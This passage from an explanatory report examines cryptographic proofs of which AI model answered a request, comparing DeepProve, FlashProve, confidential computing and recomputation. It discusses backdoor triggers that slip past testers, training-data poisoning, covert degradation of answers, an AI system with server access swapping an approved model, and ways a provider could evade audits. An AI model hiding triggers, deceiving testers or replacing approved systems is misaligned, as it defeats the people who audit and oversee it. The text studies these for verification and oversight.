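2. The testers confirm that they are working with the committed model, and include the commitment in their report.
3. The developer serves customers with proofs that match the same commitment.

This would prevent what Anchuri and colleagues call "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. It would also expose honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

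In May 2026, the AI safety organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention. FAR.AI considers such proofs feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor or user could check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version for which the results are no longer valid. Developers also have a reason to want these proofs, which would help reveal tampering by insiders.

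This is a good argument for verifiable inference, but it doesn't favor DeepProve in particular. The workshop also covered confidential computing, in which protected hardware signs a statement of what it is running, and recomputation, in which someone reruns the same inputs and compares the outputs. FAR.AI writes that zero-knowledge proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing time than the inference itself, but that the gap has been closing over the past two years.

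The value of the link also depends on the quality of the tests. If the testers missed a trigger, the proofs only confirm that customers are getting the same model, including the trigger. Proofs can reveal that a company deceived its testers by switching models, but not that the model itself deceived them.

Proofs of inference could help with one form of loss of control. Suppose an intruder, or an AI system with access to a company's servers, replaces an approved model with another. If the company's equipment acts only on outputs proven to come from the approved model, it will ignore the replacement's outputs. It will still act on the approved model's outputs, even harmful ones.

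### The Claude Fable episode

A served system can also differ from the tested one even when the weights are identical. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that openly passed some requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned to have Fable answer requests about developing frontier language models less effectively, without the user knowing.

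*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the original passage from the system card. In that passage, Anthropic said it could change the prompt, add steering vectors (lists of numbers that shift the model's internal values as it runs), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually means training a small add-on to the weights. It expected these changes to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

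Many researchers were furious. One called it "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologized the day after the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Fable's safeguard now passes such requests to an Opus model or blocks them, and tells the user.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could secretly do much the same. The company could train an honest model and then make it less honest on sensitive questions, or only for members of one political party. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and to publish "system specs" that describe how the whole deployed system behaves. It expects outside verification to come later.

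Forethought does not propose zero-knowledge proofs, but we can deduce what they would have revealed from what a proof establishes. If Anthropic had published a cryptographic commitment to Fable and supplied a proof with every answer, it could not have proved that the original model produced an answer changed by an intervention. Whether this would have exposed the intervention depends on what the commitment covers and how much of the input the customer knows.

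| Intervention | A proof exposes it if | It stays hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | The customer knows the full input, or the provider has committed to one fixed hidden prompt | The provider can choose new hidden text for each request |
| Steering vector | The committed model has no step that adds one | The committed model includes the vector and a rule for when to use it |
| Fine-tuning | The commitment covers only the original weights | The commitment also covers the add-on and a rule for when to use it |
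| Another model | The proof has to match Fable's commitment | The proof shows only that one of several approved models answered |

For example, suppose one layer of the model outputs (3, 1) and a steering vector adds (0, −2), so the next layer receives (3, −1). DeepProve checks that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output. Here the second values differ (1 and −1), so the prover would have to prove a false statement to get the steered answer accepted.

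Prompts are harder, because chat services usually put their own secret instructions before the user's text. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proofs for commercial language models, has the provider commit to these hidden prompts without revealing them. The customer knows that the provider used the committed prompt but can't read it. If the prompt has included the instruction "give poor answers about training language models" from the start, every proof will be valid. The same is true of a steering vector with a built-in rule for when to use it, which works like the trigger in the login model.

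Someone trustworthy therefore has to read what the provider has committed to. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that providers commit to their serving code, sampling settings and rules for altering a model's behavior, as well as the weights. They would also keep a signed log of changes, and independent reviewers would compare the setup with the provider's stated policy. The proposal relies on confidential computing, but a system based on DeepProve would also need such reviewers.

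The sampling settings matter because a provider that chooses tokens at random could generate ten answers with the original model and send the worst one, unless it had to commit to its random numbers beforehand.

Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. A proof based on a commitment to the weights alone therefore could not show whether those safeguards were on. To show that the biology safeguard was working, the proof would also have to cover the classifier that screens requests and the rule for what happens when it flags one.

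Proving every answer would take a lot of computation, so an auditor might ask for proofs of a random sample of past answers instead. If 0.03% of answers were degraded, the auditor would need about 10,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 7.6 minutes each, the time listed in the repository for proving 512 tokens of GPT-2 on one server, those proofs would take about 53 days, and Fable's would presumably take far longer. The auditor could do better by asking Fable about training language models, since a few such questions would probably have set off the safeguard. But that wouldn't work if a provider targeted particular people and the auditor was not one of them.

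Verifiable inference also depends on the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, covers three methods for verifying what a provider runs, including the zero-knowledge system zkLLM, and all three need the provider to take part. The only alternative in the review that customers can use alone statistically compares the service's answters with those of a reference copy of the model. In tests on a range of alterations, with an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). Customers have no reference copy of a closed model like Fable, so they could only compare its answers with its own earlier ones. A company that wanted to degrade answers secretly could decline to provide proofs, unless a law or a contract required them.

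## Can proofs cover a model's properties, its training and the largest models?

Proofs of a model's accuracy or error rates follow fairly directly from proofs of inference. Proofs of training are much harder, and the best-documented ones cover small models. Proofs of inference now work on very large models. A prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 handles a model with 400 billion parameters.

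### Accuracy and error rates

A proof about one loan application can't show how often a bank's model makes mistakes, but proofs about a few hundred applications can. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, run a secret model on a whole test set, prove each inference, and package the proofs into a statement about the model's accuracy or fairness. Two of them work at EZKL, the maker of the zkML tool that Lagrange uses as its benchmark. A bank could apply the idea like this:

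1. The bank publishes a commitment to its credit model.
2. An auditor then picks a test set of past borrowers who have either repaid or defaulted.
3. The bank runs the committed model on every borrower and proves each result.
4. The auditor checks the proofs and counts the errors. If the individual results have to stay private, the bank can prove the totals instead.

The bank has to commit first, because otherwise it could train a model on the very people in the test.

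Suppose the auditor picks 100 borrowers from the listed postcodes and 100 from elsewhere, and gets these results.

| | Listed postcodes | Other postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, rejected by the model | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 10 (20%) | 6 (30%) |
| Overall approval rate | 50% | 70% |

The bank can prove that its model rejects 20% of good borrowers in both groups and leave out the last row, where the gap is 20 percentage points. Which measure of fairness applies is a legal and moral question.

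The test set matters just as much. With only 50 good borrowers from the listed postcodes, the model's true error rate for that group could be from 11% to 33%. The set also leaves out everyone the bank turned down in the past, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. A proof fixes neither problem, but it stops the bank from misreporting the results. The proof also refers to the same commitment as the proofs for individual customers, so the results apply to the model the bank uses.

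DeepProve does not offer such proofs, or proofs of training. Gailly and colleagues present it as a system for inference, as does the accompanying code repository, and Lagrange lists proofs of fairness as a future product. The repository lists Llama 2 as a working model, although Lagrange's June press release described Llama-class models as still in development. An auditor could collect DeepProve proofs over a test set and count the results separately. At the speed the repository reports for GPT-2, proving 1,000 test passages of 512 tokens would take a little over five days on one server.

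### Proofs of training

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built an early system that also covers training. The developer first publishes commitments to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then send a question written as a function of the data and weights, and the developer computes the answer and proves that it is right. For example, a photographer could ask whether the training data contains anything that closely resembles their pictures, without seeing the data.

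The system proves each step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. In each step, the model makes predictions for a few examples, and the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Each step must start with the weights the previous step produced. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples, because a developer who chose the order might influence the result.

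The team tested this on MobileNet v2, a small image network, and on a small recommender system for films. They fine-tuned an already trained version of the image network, training it further to recognize skin diseases, flowers and cars. Its accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of what ordinary training achieved. The team's cost estimates vary a lot depending on the question.

| Audit | Model | Estimated cost |
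|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? | Film recommender | $0.42 for a rough answer, $10.59 for a precise one |
| Does the training data resemble a copyrighted work? | Flower classifier | $108 |
| How would recommendations change after different training? | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full but estimated the cost of the proofs. They point out that $8,456 is tiny compared with the $13 million a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. But a large company's main AI model would be far bigger than this recommender, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a real audit would cost.

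Proofs of training have since lagged behind proofs of inference. Some zero-knowledge systems now cover the fine-tuning of language models, usually by proving the training of a small add-on to the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* still lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. At the workshop, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proving how much computation a training run used, which would be useful if countries agreed to limit that amount.

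### Why training is harder to prove

Training repeats the work of inference many times and also calculates the weight changes. It needs more precise arithmetic too. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and each step should raise it by 0.003. If the proof system keeps only two decimal places, the weight stays at 0.50 however many steps the developer runs.

Even the rounding rule matters. Earlier systems divided 7 by 4 and rounded 1.75 down to 1. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues round to the nearest whole number, which is 2, but a proof system has to check this with whole-number equations. To divide a by c and get b, they use

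2a + c = 2cb + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 4 this becomes 18 = 8b + r, and only b = 2 and r = 2 fit. Rounding this way instead of always rounding down raised the accuracy of three versions of MobileNet by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of images. But each additional bit of precision nearly doubled the time needed to prove one training step on one image, which rose from 47.5 seconds at 12 bits to 328.3 seconds at 15.

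Another obstacle is that the weights change at every training step. FlashProve, Anthropic's new prototype, takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, and can then use that commitment for about 16 million requests. If each of 100,000 training steps needed a new commitment, the commitments alone would take more than seven years on one machine. A practical system would need a much faster way to update them.

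Anchuri and colleagues note that proofs of training can be slower because developers train models rarely. This helps with small models, but the largest training runs are so expensive that even doubling the computation would be hard to accept.

A valid proof of training would show that the developer followed a certain procedure on certain data, but not that the resulting model behaves well. Suppose an attacker slips 200 entries with "~" in the username into the data for the login model, all labeled as harmless. Honest training could then produce the trigger, with a valid proof for every step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list such data poisoning as one of two major limitations of their system; the other is that the system reveals the model's architecture. An auditor could ask how many usernames contain "~", but only if they already suspected that symbol.

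Nobody can reliably predict a large model's behavior from its data and training procedure, so testers still have to examine the finished model even if the data is clean. Proofs of training are more useful for factual questions about the data, such as whether a developer used a banned dataset.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on November 2, 2026, with co-authors from the blockchain company StarkWare and universities including EPFL and MIT. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that part of it is split into many sub-networks and it uses only a few of them for each token. About 17 billion parameters are active at a time, and the prover only has to process those, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.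 The prover loads the weights one piece at a time, so it needs only one 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

The table sets FlashProve's figures beside those in Lagrange's repository.

| | FlashProve | DeepProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (17 billion active) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| Hardware for proving | One Nvidia H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | 24 CPU cores, no GPU |
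| Length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | About 1.1 tokens a second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 10.7 MiB |
| Time to verify | About 17 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

FlashProve was about 100 times as fast as DeepProve, on a model that uses 137 times as many parameters for each token. Some of that speedup comes from its GPU, since the DeepProve figures above are for CPUs. Lagrange's repository includes a GPU version of DeepProve, but nobody has published a test of both systems on the same model and machine, so the table doesn't establish which method is more efficient. Still, Anthropic has proved inferences of a far larger model than any in Lagrange's published results.

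The speed of 110 tokens a second also depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prover reaches that speed with a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes to prove. With a single request, it proves about 17 tokens a second, so a customer with one full-length request would wait about a minute for the proof. The tests used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, and as with DeepProve, the proof applies only to the version tested.

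Proving took about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Only one earlier system had proved Maverick's inferences, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The overhead is still too high for a provider to prove every answer, but the provider could prove a sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to 10% to the GPU time. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

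Sampling could also expose rare interventions like the one Anthropic planned for Fable. The audit of 10,000 answers would take 53 days with DeepProve and GPT-2, but about 26 hours with FlashProve and Maverick on one H100, even with answers twice as long. Fable may be larger than Maverick, but such an audit no longer looks absurd.

The length limit is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, or roughly 750 English words. Many chat services insert longer instructions than that before the user's first question, and an AI agent working on a software project may read hundreds of times as much. The limit may not last long. A startup called Attestable announced a system in August 2026 with a window of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, though the company labels its speed measurements "alpha results".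 Proof size may also be manageable. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of the DeepSeek model whose proofs stay the same size however much computation they cover, because the system keeps proving that earlier proofs are valid.

Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda." Claude helped build the system, and because its design choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the protocol's paper, Lean version and working code all match.

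FlashProve has two verifiers, a slow one written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. They agreed on every test proof. FlashProve offers better evidence of soundness than Lagrange's 12 million production proofs, because it includes a mathematical argument that false statements will fail verification. But the prover has no such formal backing. A bug there shouldn't get a false statement past a sound verifier, though it could leak information about the weights.

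The developers have no plans to use FlashProve at Anthropic or any other lab, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

### Confidential computing and recomputation

Auditors have two main alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs for finding out which model answered. Both usually need much less computation but require more trust.

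| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the verifier software | For FlashProve, 70 to 95 times the GPU time of the original inference |
| Confidential computing | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the physical security of the machine | Special chips and protection against tampering |
| Recomputation | Whoever reruns the model, and the provider's log of inputs and outputs | Up to one more inference per check, and a secure place to run it |

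In confidential computing, the chip holds a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software and model it loads, signs the fingerprint, and runs everything in encrypted memory. The customer checks the signature. The provider can keep using floating-point numbers and random sampling, because the signature covers the whole program and the chip doesn't have to prove each multiplication.

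But an attacker with the right equipment and access to the machine may be able to extract the key and sign false statements. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. These systems are also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. If a hostile government controls the data center, signatures from its chips are insufficient on their own, according to the summary.

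Recomputation is simpler. The checker already has the full answer, so it can rerun the model on all its tokens in one pass, which is often faster than generating the text again. If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can do this.

But honest reruns may not match. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that language models give varying results even when the software always picks the top-scoring token. One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 once more. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the software picks. Engineers can keep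 the order the same, but this makes the model somewhat slower. Roy Rinberg, who co-wrote FlashProve, presented a prototype at the May workshop that deals with such differences.

Keeping a model secret raises another problem, because a second party needs the weights to rerun it. The provider could allow reruns only inside its own data center, but then the auditor has to trust the provider's machines. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, the client finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, then checks only that step. Finding it among a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

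Other methods give up some certainty to save computing. Anchuri and colleagues also propose checking only a few random paths through the network, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. This reliably detects a substantially different model but may miss a subtle change, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a low-overhead check on the model to systems that already hide the user's data from the provider. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one version ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in the paper's comparison. The guarantees are weaker, and the comparison predates FlashProve.

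An auditor will usually do better with recomputation if the model is open. Confidential computing is probably the practical choice for checking large numbers of routine answers from a secret model. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra computation when the weights have to stay secret, the provider controls the machines, and the auditor doesn't trust the chips. It is also useful when many people need to check the same evidence, perhaps years later, because anyone with the proof and the commitment can do so without the provider's help.

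Two rival governments that had agreed to serve only approved models would be in this position. Neither would want to hand over its weights or rely on chips in the other's data centers. Anthropic suggests this kind of use for FlashProve, as part of a toolkit for checking that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. But proofs would cover only the answers each side chose to prove. Inspectors would need tools such as the power sensors researchers discussed at the May workshop to find out whether other chips were secretly training a new model.
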